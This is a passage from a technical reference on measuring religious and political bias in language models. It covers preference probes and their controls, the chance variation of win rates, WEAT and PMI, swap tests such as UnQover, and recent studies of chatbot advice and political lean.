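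A more targeted control shuffles labels only among examples that match on a known confounding factor. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it solve a task directly. Vectors from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To account for this, the paper trained control probes on labels shuffled only among vectors at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For a preference probe, the obvious confounding factor is word frequency. A researcher could shuffle the "positive" and "negative" labels only among equally common words and measure how far the real probe's accuracy exceeds the control's.

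Tang and colleagues chose a linear probe partly because of Hewitt and Liang's warning, but they report no control task. Memorisation can't explain the probe's 93% accuracy when they moved it between feelings, deeds and numbers, because each set used different words. Memorisation could inflate the accuracy within one set if a word such as "happy" appears in both a training pair and a test pair. Splitting the data by word instead of by pair prevents this.

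The win rates need their own control. Suppose that two branches of Religion A have the vectors (1, 3) and (2, 4), and two branches of Religion B have (3, 1) and (4, 2). A probe that uses only the first number gives B a win rate of 100%, and one that uses only the second gives A 100%, even if neither number has anything to do with good or bad. If two groups occupy different parts of the space, many directions will favour one of them. To control for this, a researcher can train a few hundred probes on randomly relabelled emotion words and apply each to the religions. The real probe fails the check if its win rate lies well within the spread of theirs.

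### Is 50% the neutral point?

Comparing a win rate with 50% assumes that two groups of words will score the same on average unless the model associates one of them with better things. But the probe's score may also depend on how common or long the words are, or whether they end in "-ism", and the two groups may differ in any of these ways.

The remedy is to run the probe on groups that nobody has a stake in, such as rivers and lakes, dog breeds and cat breeds, or card games and board games. These comparisons should use the same prompt and the same number of words as the religious ones, and the words should be about as frequent. A religion's 60% win rate would stand out if twenty such comparisons all gave win rates between 45% and 55%, but not if they ranged from 35% to 65%. Tang and colleagues tested their win rates only against 50%, so we don't know which range is closer to the truth.

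In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) re-examined a bias measure for fixed word vectors by Manzini and colleagues, which averages cosine distances and treats a distance of 1 as unbiased. For religion, vectors trained on Reddit had an average distance of 0.859, about 0.14 below 1. They then measured the distances from the same religious words to a list of supposedly neutral words, including "hamburger" and "velociraptor". Only 56% of these distances were within 0.14 of 1, so by the same standard almost half of the neutral comparisons would also count as biased.

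The control words also changed the result for stereotypes. In all three sets of vectors tested, words for a religion were no closer overall to the stereotypes of that religion than to those of the other two. Individual words differed, though. The words closest to "muslim" tended to be stereotypes of Muslims, while "priest" showed no clear pattern.

Neutral words need checking too. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's neutral list includes "parable", "epistles", "mystical" and "damned", which are hardly neutral on the subject of religion. Including these words probably makes the neutral list more similar to the religious words, so a real association looks smaller.

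Simple arithmetic can also show whether a set of percentages could be win rates. If every word in a list meets every other word equally often, the win rates must average 50%, because each win for one word is a loss for another. The sample table in *BiasProbe*, an online demonstration of Tang and colleagues' probe, gives 100% to both "democrat" and "libertarian", 82% to "republican" and 44% to "authoritarian". These average about 82%, and two words that meet each other can't both win every time. The demonstration is evidently computing something else, so its percentages can't be used as win rates.

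### How much can a win rate vary by chance?

Comparing ten branches of one religion with ten branches of another gives 100 pairs. Tang and colleagues tested their results with the Clopper–Pearson method, which assumes that the comparisons are independent. If they were, like 100 tosses of a fair coin, the win rate would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. But each branch appears in ten pairs, so the comparisons are not independent. A branch with a very low score loses all ten of its comparisons, and replacing it with one that wins all ten changes the win rate by 10 points.

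The following calculation of the effect is original to this reference. Suppose each word has one fixed score and the words for both religions are drawn at random from the same population, so there is no real difference between them. The number of pairs the first religion wins is then the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard measure for comparing two ranked groups. The win rate is this statistic divided by the total number of pairs.

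The variance of the number of wins (the square of its standard deviation) has two parts:

- Each pair contributes 1/4, as a coin toss would. For 100 pairs, this makes 25.
- Pairs that share a word tend to go the same way. A word from A beats two words from B with probability 1/3, because each of the three is equally likely to have the highest score. If the pairs were independent, the probability would be 1/4. The difference, 1/12, is added for every such combination. Each of the 100 pairs shares a word with 18 others, which makes 1,800 combinations and adds 150.

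The total is 175, and its square root is 13.2. The win rate therefore has a standard deviation of about 13 points, not 5. By chance alone, about a third of such comparisons would give a win rate below 37% or above 63%. For groups of m and n words, the general formula is:

standard deviation of the win rate = √((m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n))

In Tang and colleagues' table, each religion's win rate is its average against the other two, so it compares ten words with twenty. For politics, Tang and colleagues mention 70 left- and right-wing ideologies and 98 authoritarian and libertarian ones, but don't make clear whether these are totals or the number on each side. The table below covers both possibilities and assumes the two sides are the same size.

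| Comparison | Words | Standard deviation | Range covering 95% of chance results | Win rates outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One religion against the other two | 10 and 20 | 11.4 points | 27.7–72.3% | 0 of 39 |
| Reformist against traditional branches | 15 and 12 | 11.4 points | 27.7–72.3% | 0 of 13 |
| Left against right | 35 and 35 | 6.9 points | 36.4–63.6% | 5 of 13 |
| Left against right | 70 and 70 | 4.9 points | 40.4–59.6% | 7 of 13 |
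| Libertarian against authoritarian | 49 and 49 | 5.9 points | 38.5–61.5% | 7 of 13 |
| Libertarian against authoritarian | 98 and 98 | 4.1 points | 41.9–58.1% | 10 of 13 |

About half of the political results can be distinguished from chance, but none of the religious ones can. The published significance tests give a very different impression. For example, a 53.7% win rate for reformist branches in the smallest CodeLLaMA is significant by those tests, although it is only a third of a standard deviation from 50%.

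The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because each published figure averages three probes. If the three ranked the words independently, the standard deviation for religion would drop to 6.6 points, and six of the 39 religious win rates would fall outside the range, compared with about two expected by chance. But the probes transferred well between feelings, deeds and numbers, which suggests that their rankings are similar and that the larger standard deviation is closer to the truth.

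Assuming fixed scores is also a simplification, since a word's hidden vector changes with the prompt. If scores were mostly noise from one prompt to the next, the pairs would be nearly independent. Repeating each comparison many times averages out this noise, but not the effect of an unusual word that happens to be on the list. However, the true uncertainty could exceed 13 points because branches of one religion are more alike than random words. For example, ten names that all end in "Judaism" provide less evidence than ten unrelated words.

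Islam's low win rate is an average over thirteen models, but all thirteen compared the same thirty branches. If a few of the Islamic names have bad associations in English for reasons specific to those names, every model trained on English text may learn those associations, so adding more models helps less than it seems to.

Comparing two models on the same words is much safer than relying on one model's result, because a word that happens to favor one side affects both models. The drop in the left's win rate after GPT-J was trained on 4chan is therefore stronger evidence than either model's win rate alone. The same reasoning applies to comparing a base model with its chat version.

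These results don't show that the models treat the religions equally, because ten branches per religion are too few to tell. Detecting a true win rate of 55% at two standard deviations would take about 270 words in each group, and no religion has that many well-known branches. Researchers could add words for buildings, holidays, scriptures and clergy, as the better association tests do. Sample size isn't the same problem for someone interested only in these particular branches, because the list is then the whole population. But they could conclude only that the model ranks these ten branches lower, not that it disfavours Islam in general.

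The association test avoids this mistake because its permutation test shuffles words rather than pairs. A preference probe can do the same by randomly regrouping the twenty branches and checking how often the resulting win rate is at least as far from 50% as the real one.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak are more critical of the association test. They simulated it with eight words per group and no built-in bias, and picked out an unusual run with an effect size of 1.27. They report that about 38% of 10,000 further runs were at least as extreme. The 38% figure appears to be an error, because with eight independent words per group, fewer than 1% of runs should reach 1.27. Their proposed remedy is still good. They give every word its own average distance, estimate these together with the group averages, and report a range of plausible values. On the usual short word lists, these ranges were wide and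 in most cases gave no strong reason to claim a systematic bias.

### What does "more positive" mean for a religion?

A probe that works on data like its training set may fail on other data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. One probe on the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 was right 98.8% of the time on examples like those it was trained on. On two other collections of harmful requests, it was right only 7.5% and 11.9% of the time, far worse than guessing. The paper suggests comparing a probe with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. If the classifier does about as well, the probe may have learned surface patterns.

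Tang and colleagues' probe transferred much better, but only between sets with agreed answers. A probe that stopped measuring positivity when applied to religions would still produce a normal-looking win rate.

Probes trained on the three sets could also measure different things when applied to religions. A probe trained on numbers might favour the religion with more followers. Applying it to large and small animals, or to populous and sparsely populated countries, would test this. A probe trained on emotions might give a low score to any group that people associate with suffering. "Orphan" presumably appears near many sad words, so it could score low even if the model doesn't dislike orphans. English text about Jews includes a great deal about persecution and the Holocaust, so Judaism could also score low on this probe without any hostility in the text or in the model.

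Reporting the three win rates separately would help tell these possibilities apart. If a religion scores low on emotions but high on moral deeds, the model seems to represent it more as a victim than as a villain. Averaging all three probes hides this difference, and a high score for size could cancel out a low score for morality.

Even a low score on moral deeds could have several causes. One is that the model may have learned how people write about the group. A model trained on hostile articles about a religion needs that information to predict similar articles. The information would lower the group's score whether or not the model treats the group's members any worse.

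A model that can recognise how a group writes does not necessarily favour that group. The hidden vectors of the model in Tam's study distinguish Republicans' tweets from Democrats', but the model could favour either party or neither.

To say that a model prefers a group, we need evidence that its behavior favors the group, for example by choosing it, accepting its members' claims more readily or helping them more often. Despite its name, a "preference probe" can give a high win rate even when the model has no preference.

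Belinkov reviews experiments on whether models use the information that probes find, and the results are mixed. In one, removing grammatical information that probes could predict accurately from the vectors didn't necessarily reduce the model's performance much. In another, researchers used a probe to adjust the vectors, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. Researchers have also trained a model on data in which a property was the same in every example, and therefore useless for the task, and a probe could still learn to predict that property. So a politically informative direction may be a by-product of learning to model text, with little influence on how the model treats people.

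### Does the result survive new words, prompts and seeds?

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) provide the most systematic test in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, although they studied gender bias in fixed word vectors. They trained two kinds of word vectors on three collections of text, 32 times each, changing only the random seed between runs. The seed affects details such as the vectors' starting values. They then scored thousands of words for gender bias using 23 pairs of gendered words, such as "father" and "mother", and three scoring rules.

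The seed had little effect on the scores. For most words the reliability was above 0.6, where 1 means that the scores agree perfectly across seeds. Unreliable scores were more common among rare words. In vectors trained on Wikipedia with word2vec's method, reliability was below 0.5 for only 0.01% of the 10,000 most common English words, but for 0.1% of the whole vocabulary. Du and colleagues advise checking rare words individually, which include the names of small religious branches and obscure ideologies.

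The scoring rule mattered more. The three rules broadly agreed on which words leaned male or female, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.92, but for most individual words they disagreed on how the score varied from one gendered pair to another. Different words for the same concept, such as "poetry" and "drama" for the arts, gave mostly consistent scores.

*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) found that bias scores depended heavily on which gendered pair the researcher chose and on whether the word was singular or plural. The measures also couldn't reliably predict the gender of words that have one by definition, which any gender measure should get right. A researcher studying religion could run a similar test using words with undisputed associations, such as "charity" and "inquisition".

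Nobody has published a comparable study of preference probes on religion or politics, but Tang and colleagues found that their probe's accuracy depended significantly on which of the three sets they used. They cite Du and colleagues as a reason to average over all three, but the figures for each set would show whether the probes agree on Islam.

Retraining a large language model from scratch with a new seed usually takes too much compute. A researcher can still retrain the probe on random subsets of the training pairs, and write a second list of words for each group without looking at the first results. Splitting an existing list in half is less useful. With five branches per religion, the standard deviation is 19 points, so one half could easily favour Christianity and the other Islam by chance.

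The prompt also needs varying, for example by asking which word is "better" or "more admirable". *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* reports that tests that insert an explicit group name into a fixed sentence consistently made language models seem to treat text associated with White people as negative unusually often. The paper attributes this to systematic distortion from the templates. New seeds and word lists would not remove such a distortion, because every comparison would still use the same sentence.

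Different kinds of measurement may not agree. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* compared tests based on the probabilities a model gives to words with tests of whether the model classifies one sentence as following from another. The correlation between the two kinds was very low, and so was the correlation among the sentence-based tests themselves. If a probe shows a left-leaning preference under every prompt and word list but another method finds none, the probe's result may be repeatable and still describe only what that probe measures.

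## Testing whether the pattern appears in the model's answers

A model can represent one religion more favourably than another and still treat their members alike. The later layers may not use the difference, which is why researchers test directions by steering. Post-training may have taught the model to decline to answer or to give both sides. The difference may also be irrelevant to the task. For example, a model that associates a religion with dishonesty can still grade a believer's arithmetic correctly.

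### Do the two kinds of measure agree?

The best-known comparison, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), used fixed word vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the vectors' WEAT scores with the errors of systems that used those vectors for practical tasks, in more than one language. They checked whether each system recognised true cases equally often in both groups, and whether its positive predictions were right equally often for both. More biased vectors went with more biased systems only in very restricted settings. In many other settings, the two were unrelated or negatively correlated. The researchers advised against using the WEAT to measure model bias, but considered it useful for studying bias in human texts.

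Part of the disagreement came from mismatched word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the comparison but calculates the WEAT with words from the application tests. Agreement was then moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but there was still little or none for detecting hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes an internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with output measures when both used the same dataset. When the internal measure used a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the output measure. Anyone testing whether Islam's low win rate reaches the answers should therefore use the same names for Islam in both tests.

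Newer models show a similar gap. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. For each surname, the models first divided 100 points among outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. Seven of the eight gave significantly more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones, and in Gemini the difference was 62 points. The models then scored applicants who differed only in surname for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. In five models, the surname's effect on the scores was within 0.1 standard deviations, a range Abdullah X had chosen in advance to count as practically zero. The other three gave less precise or borderline results, with no consistent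 advantage for elite names.

Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The effects on decisions were also so small that there was little variation to predict. Gemini's result is more informative. The model inferred high status from every elite surname even when it could decline to answer, yet its scores for applicants hardly changed.

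This result may not apply to associations in hidden vectors, because Abdullah X measured the association through forced answers. Its main test also gave the models explicit weights for scoring applicants. An open question, such as whether to join a religion, leaves much more room for an association to affect the answer.

### Changing only the group's name

Abdullah X's decision test uses the swap design, the most common way to test a model's answers. The researcher sends the same prompt several times, changing only the group's name. If the answers differ consistently, the name must be the cause.

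Swapping the groups isn't enough when both appear in one prompt. *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (Li, Khot and colleagues, 2020) uses questions whose answers aren't in the text. In one passage, a Christian man has a fierce fight with a Muslim man, and the question is who looked like a criminal. An unbiased model should favor neither man. But the models often chose a person because of where they appeared in the passage, and many gave much the same answer when the question was negated.

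Their method, UnQover, therefore uses four versions of each question. The table shows RoBERTa's scores for two people living in the same city. RoBERTa is an early language model that was trained further to answer questions.

| Named first | Question | Gerald | Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald | Who was a hunter? | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Jennifer | Who was a hunter? | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gerald | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.35 | 0.62 |
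| Jennifer | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.12 | 0.86 |

From the first row alone, the model seems to think that Jennifer is the hunter. But she also scores higher as the person who can never be one, so the model partly just favours her name. To remove this effect, the researcher averages over the two orders and subtracts the score for the negated question:

name's score = average for the question − average for the negated question

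bias toward A = (A's score − B's score) / 2

Gerald's score is 0.40 − 0.235 = 0.165, and Jennifer's is 0.59 − 0.74 = −0.15. The bias toward Gerald as the hunter is (0.165 + 0.15) / 2, or about 0.16. Li and colleagues print 0.31, which omits the division by two in their formula. Either way, the result is the opposite of what the first row suggests.

For religion, they combined 11 groups with 50 negative attributes. Across five question-answering models, Muslims ranked as the group most associated with these attributes, and this result was largely consistent between models. The average scores were tiny, at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. But for the most biased combinations of religion and attribute, the models chose the same religion in nearly every comparison.

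The final training also affected how much bias appeared in the answers. The same underlying models gave less biased answers after learning from questions about news articles than after learning from SQuAD, another collection of questions. No one could have predicted this difference from the models' original vectors alone.

### Violence in GPT-3's completions

Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, found a much larger asymmetry in GPT-3, an OpenAI model without chat training. They had it complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" 100 times, and 23% of the completions were "terrorist" or a related word. None of the other five religious groups had a stereotyped completion that common. For "Jewish", 5% of the completions were "money".

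They also had it continue a sentence about two Muslims walking into an unspecified place. Of 100 continuations, 66 contained words related to violence, compared with about 15 when the sentence was about Christians. The count is rough because the keyword list matches parts of words and includes some with harmless uses. "Ax" matches "taxi", and "shot" matches "Two shots of vodka", which appears in one of the published continuations. But they used the same list for every religion, so these false matches are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

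Putting a sentence such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the prompt made violent completions less common. With the six most effective adjectives, their share fell to 20%, still higher than for Christians. "Calm" made no significant difference, although it is closer than "hard-working" to the opposite of "violent". Abid and colleagues suggest that the effective adjectives worked by steering the story toward another subject. If so, the model still associated Muslims with violence, and the added sentence only made that association less relevant to the completion.

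### Advice about changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, May 2026) reports a swap test of 20 recent models. In each prompt, a simulated user says that they have belonged to one religion all their life, now feel drawn to another, and would like the model's thoughts. The prompts cover every ordered pair of 14 religious categories, including atheists and agnostics, for a total of 182 prompts per model. GPT 5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). On a sample of 28 answers, its ratings agreed closely with those of six people.

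Each category has an average rating for joining it and another for leaving it. The difference between the two shows whether the models favour the category:

preference = average rating for joining − average rating for leaving

Catholicism ranked first, followed by the Bahá'í and Sikh faiths. Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics ranked last. All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses.

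| Category | Joining | Leaving | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Encouraged | About neutral | Positive |
| Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist | About the same as leaving | About the same as joining | Near zero |
| Atheist, agnostic | Encouraged | Encouraged more | Negative |
| Jehovah's Witness | Discouraged | Encouraged | Negative |

Atheists and Jehovah's Witnesses are close together in the ranking for different reasons. The models tended to support people who wanted to become atheists, but were even more supportive of atheists who wanted to become religious. They warned people against joining the Jehovah's Witnesses. For example, GPT 5.4 told a Protestant about pressure to conform and the shunning of former members.

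Israelsen and colleagues don't claim that these differences are biases, since a religion's demands on its members, or its openness to converts, could justify some of them. They suspect that post-training plays a large part, because the models' patterns differ more than the researchers would expect from raw training text alone. The results can't show this, because they don't include the base versions of the models and because companies' training texts also differ.

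The models also differed from one another, so a person who asks one chatbot for advice may get an answer quite unlike the average. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it. Grok 4.20 also favoured atheism and agnosticism, unlike most other models.

### Why Islam no longer comes last

The older results were unfavorable to Islam. It was closer to negative words than Christianity was in fixed word vectors, had the lowest average win rate in Tang and colleagues' probe, and ranked last in UnQover and the GPT-3 experiments. In the conversion study, however, both Sunni and Shiite Islam ranked near the middle.

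The choice of categories may be one reason. Every conversion counts as joining one category and leaving another, so the preferences for the 14 categories must average zero. A value near zero means the models treated Islam about as well as the average category on the list. The older tests compared fewer religions, and Tang and colleagues compared only three. If Tang and colleagues had included Jehovah's Witnesses, Islam might not have come last in their test either.

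The studies also asked different questions. Abid and colleagues counted violent words in stories about Muslims, and UnQover asked which person fitted a negative description. The conversion study asked for advice for someone who might become a Muslim. A model could associate Islam with news about terrorism and still recommend reading the Quran and talking to an imam, because it has learned how to give personal advice.

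Post-training could also explain the change. Abid and colleagues' results became well known, and developers have had five years to train their models not to produce such answers. I expect they have put less effort into answers about Jehovah's Witnesses, but nobody outside the companies can check this for most of the 20 models.

If developers mainly changed the answers, Islam should still score low in a preference probe of the newer models' hidden vectors, but its score should have risen if the associations themselves have weakened. Several of the 20 models, including Llama 4 Scout, have public weights, so a researcher could run the probe on all 14 categories and compare its ranking with the one from the same model's answers.

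### When models don't mention religion

A swap test names a religion in every prompt, so it can't detect a model that leaves religion out of its answers when the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models 150 questions that didn't mention religion, on matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. Only about 8% of the answers referred to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader.

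Wingate and colleagues also asked 1,125 people in the United States whether they would expect answers to such questions to refer to religion. On average people said "maybe", but the models referred to religion far less often than that suggests. The gap is partly due to selection, because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the largest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers. So the 8% doesn't describe everyday questions in general.

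What counts as an omission is also debatable. One of their examples is GPT-5.4's answer to how old the universe is, which gave 13.8 billion years and didn't mention creation stories. Another answer received no credit although it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", who could reasonably count as a religious leader.

The study is still useful for interpreting symmetrical results. A model that never mentions religion treats all religions equally, but someone who considers prayer a normal response to grief may not find its advice neutral.

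### Swapping politicians' names

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles. Seven models classified each sentence, in six languages, as positive, negative or neutral about the politician, which produced nearly 25 million answers.

The sentences already had correct labels, and the researchers kept only those in which changing the politician's name wouldn't make the statement false or ungrammatical. The correct label therefore stays the same for every politician. If a model's answer changes with the name, the model has made a mistake, even if the politician deserves criticism. This result is easier to interpret than a preference for one religion over another, where there is no correct answer.

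The models rated sentences naming politicians of the left, centre-left and centre more positively, and sentences naming politicians of the right and far right more negatively. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Larger models were more biased than smaller ones, possibly because they contain more information about individual politicians.

As a control, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones matched for gender, birth year and country. The answers then varied less, so part of the bias comes from what the models have learned about the real people. Some variation remained, which suggests that even an unknown name can affect the rating.

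This result is in the same direction as the left-wing preference that Tang and colleagues' probe found, which is some evidence that the political asymmetry in the representations carries over to the answers. The evidence is indirect, because one study used ideologies and the other used people, and they tested mostly different models.

### Left-leaning or in the middle?

Two tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In June, the Washington Post tested whether chatbots gave balanced answers on controversial political issues (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Even Grok and Arya, which their makers present as alternatives to left-leaning chatbots, leaned left more often than not. Gemini 3.1 Pro was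 the exception, giving both sides in 93% of cases.

In October, a press release titled *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* reported the opposite for Sweden (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026). The underlying study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), had six models write about 107 political proposals, using 77 kinds of writing task such as essays, speeches and social media posts. Each task had neutral, favourable and opposing versions, for a total of 148,302 texts. Another model classified how far each text supported the proposal, and the researchers compared the texts from the neutral versions with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple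 comparisons.

The country explains part of the contrast. A text that supports a large welfare state can count as left-wing in the United States and near the middle in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues point to an earlier American study with a similar design, in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. So using writing tasks is not enough to make a left-wing lean disappear.

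The two tests also measure different things. The Post reports the share of answers that argue only for one side. The Swedish study averages each model's distance from a party over 97 proposals, so a left-wing text on one issue can offset a right-wing text on another. Both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the Swedish study, on 38 of the 107 issues, it usually wrote only in favour of the proposal, but its overall position was in the middle.

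That can happen because the models tended to support whatever proposal they received. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals when given the neutral prompts. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites agreement. On a scale from −2 to 2, the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favour of a third legal gender, but also 0.79 in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act. A model that supports proposals from both left and right will look moderate, whatever its associations are. To correct for this, researchers could also test the reverse of each proposal, much as UnQover uses negated questions.

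Grok's answers show that the Swedish test can still detect political differences. They opposed a third legal gender and supported repealing the Act more strongly than the other models' answers did. They were also more favourable toward deporting people for minor offences and banning burqas in public.

Another weakness of the distance measure is that each party's position is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no neutral option. A model that always writes neutral text scores 0, so it is 1 point from a party that mildly agrees and 2 points from one that completely agrees. It will therefore be closest to the party with the mildest answers, even if that party is well to the left or right. This matters most for GPT, which wrote mainly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Its closeness to the Social Democrats could reflect how firmly the parties answered as much as which policies they support.

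The lack of statistical significance also doesn't show that the models are equally close to all parties. To claim that, the researchers would need to set a margin in advance and show that the differences fall within it, as Abdullah X did for surnames.

In a Danish study from the same year, researchers asked several leading models to take positions on statements from tests that Danish voters use to compare candidates. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reported the results under the title *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. Denmark, like Sweden, has many parties and a large welfare state, so this finding makes it less likely that having many parties is enough to produce a verdict of neutrality. However, these models had to state a position instead of writing a text, and a model may well take a side on a questionnaire and still write a balanced essay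 on the same issue.

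## Measuring the training text and comparing it with the model

If a model learned to favour one religion or party from its training text, the text should show a matching pattern. There is a mathematical reason to expect this for fixed word vectors, because training builds them almost entirely from which words appear near each other. No such proof exists for a chatbot's hidden vectors, so researchers measure the text and the model separately and check whether they agree. The main studies so far compare the text with the model's answers, not its hidden vectors.

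### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a text links two words. It compares how often the words appear near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log( #(w, c) × N / (#(w) × #(c)) )

Here #(w, c) is the number of times c appears near w, #(w) and #(c) are the totals for each word, and N is the total number of pairs of neighbouring words in the text. The logarithm is natural. A PMI of 0 means the words appear together exactly as often as they would by chance.

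Suppose a text has 10 million pairs. Religion A appears in 20,000 of them, Religion B in 5,000, and "kind" and "cruel" in 10,000 each. By chance, A would appear near each adjective 20,000 × 10,000 / 10,000,000 = 20 times, and B would appear near each 5 times.

| Pair | Found in the text | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and "kind" | 80 | 20 | 1.39 |
| A and "cruel" | 20 | 20 | 0 |
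| B and "kind" | 10 | 5 | 0.69 |
| B and "cruel" | 20 | 5 | 1.39 |

Both religions appear near "cruel" 20 times, but B has a higher PMI with "cruel" because the text mentions B only a quarter as often as A. Subtracting each religion's PMI with "cruel" from its PMI with "kind" gives 1.39 for A and −0.69 for B, a gap of 2.08 in A's favour. The total frequencies of the words cancel out of this gap, so the four counts in the table are enough to calculate it: log((80/20) / (10/20)) = log 8 = 2.08.

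PMI is unstable for rare words. If B never appeared near "kind", its PMI with that word would be minus infinity, and a single new sentence could make it finite. Researchers often add a small number to every count, or replace all negative PMI values with 0. Replacing negative values is risky in a study of bias, because it hides the difference between a religion that writers rarely call kind and one they call kind about as often as chance predicts.

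### Why word vectors follow the counts

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that the main training method of word2vec approximates a table of PMI values. The method gives each word two vectors, a word vector and a context vector, which stands for the word when it is another word's neighbour. Most people throw the context vectors away after training. For every real pair of neighbours, the method also draws k random pairs and learns to tell the real pairs from the random ones. If it fits the text perfectly, the following holds for every pair:

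word vector · context vector = PMI − log k

The dot means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results, as for cosine similarity but without dividing by the lengths.

In the example above, with k = 5, the 80 real pairs of A and "kind" push the product up, while random draws produce the same pair about 5 × 20 = 100 times and push it down. Training fits e^(product) to the odds that a pair is real, which are 80 to 100 here. The product is therefore log 0.8 = −0.22, which equals 1.39 − log 5. Since log k is the same for every pair, it cancels when we compare religions, and the gap between A and B is also 2.08 in the vectors.

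A perfect fit requires vectors long enough for every product to take its own value, and real vectors are much too short for that. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors of at most 1,000 numbers. With k = 5, vectors of 500 numbers fell 36% short of the best possible value of the training objective, and those of 1,000 fell 7% short. The method also fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones, so it probably represents small religions less accurately.

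The proof also differs from the usual association tests because it concerns a word vector and a context vector, while the tests compare two word vectors. An asymmetry in the text should therefore reappear in the word vectors, though not necessarily at the same size.

### When vectors exaggerate the text

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) measured how much the size of a word's gender association changes between the training text and the model. They trained word2vec on Wikipedia and gave each word two scores in the same units. The first is calculated from counts and measures how strongly the word is linked with men or women in the text. The second measures how far the word's vector lies along the direction from "woman" to "man", averaged over ten such pairs. The table gives average sizes, ignoring whether a word leans male or female.

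| Words | In the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 neutral words, such as "speed" | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words with a gender by definition, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |

On average, the neutral words scored the same in the text and the vectors, while the stereotyped words were almost 80% more gendered in the vectors. "Nurse" went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the vectors, where negative means female. Individual words could also switch gender, as "architect" did, from slightly female in the text to male in the vectors. Putting both scores in the same units required estimating two constants, and a bad estimate could create a false amplification. The stable scores of the neutral words suggest this didn't happen, because a wrong scale should have changed them too.

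Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to words that appear in similar contexts. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" have similar vectors because both appear near words about cities, even if few sentences mention both. Similarly, if "Islam" and "bomb" both often appear near "police" and "attack" in news reports, their vectors could become more similar than how often they appear together would justify. The experiment covered only gender, so it doesn't show whether religious stereotypes are amplified by a similar amount. Repeating it for religion would require a public text collection and a list of matched pairs such as "church" and "mosque".

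The same paper explains why the WEAT tends to overestimate bias. Cosine similarity divides by the length of each vector, and frequent words have longer vectors. If the text links a religion equally with "kind" and "cruel", its cosines with the two words will therefore differ when one word is more common. With only one word in each list, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. In the vectors that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested, "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". The dot product with a direction, which the researchers used instead, is better for comparing vectors with counts because it corresponds to a known quantity in the text.

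### Supreme Court cases in five text collections

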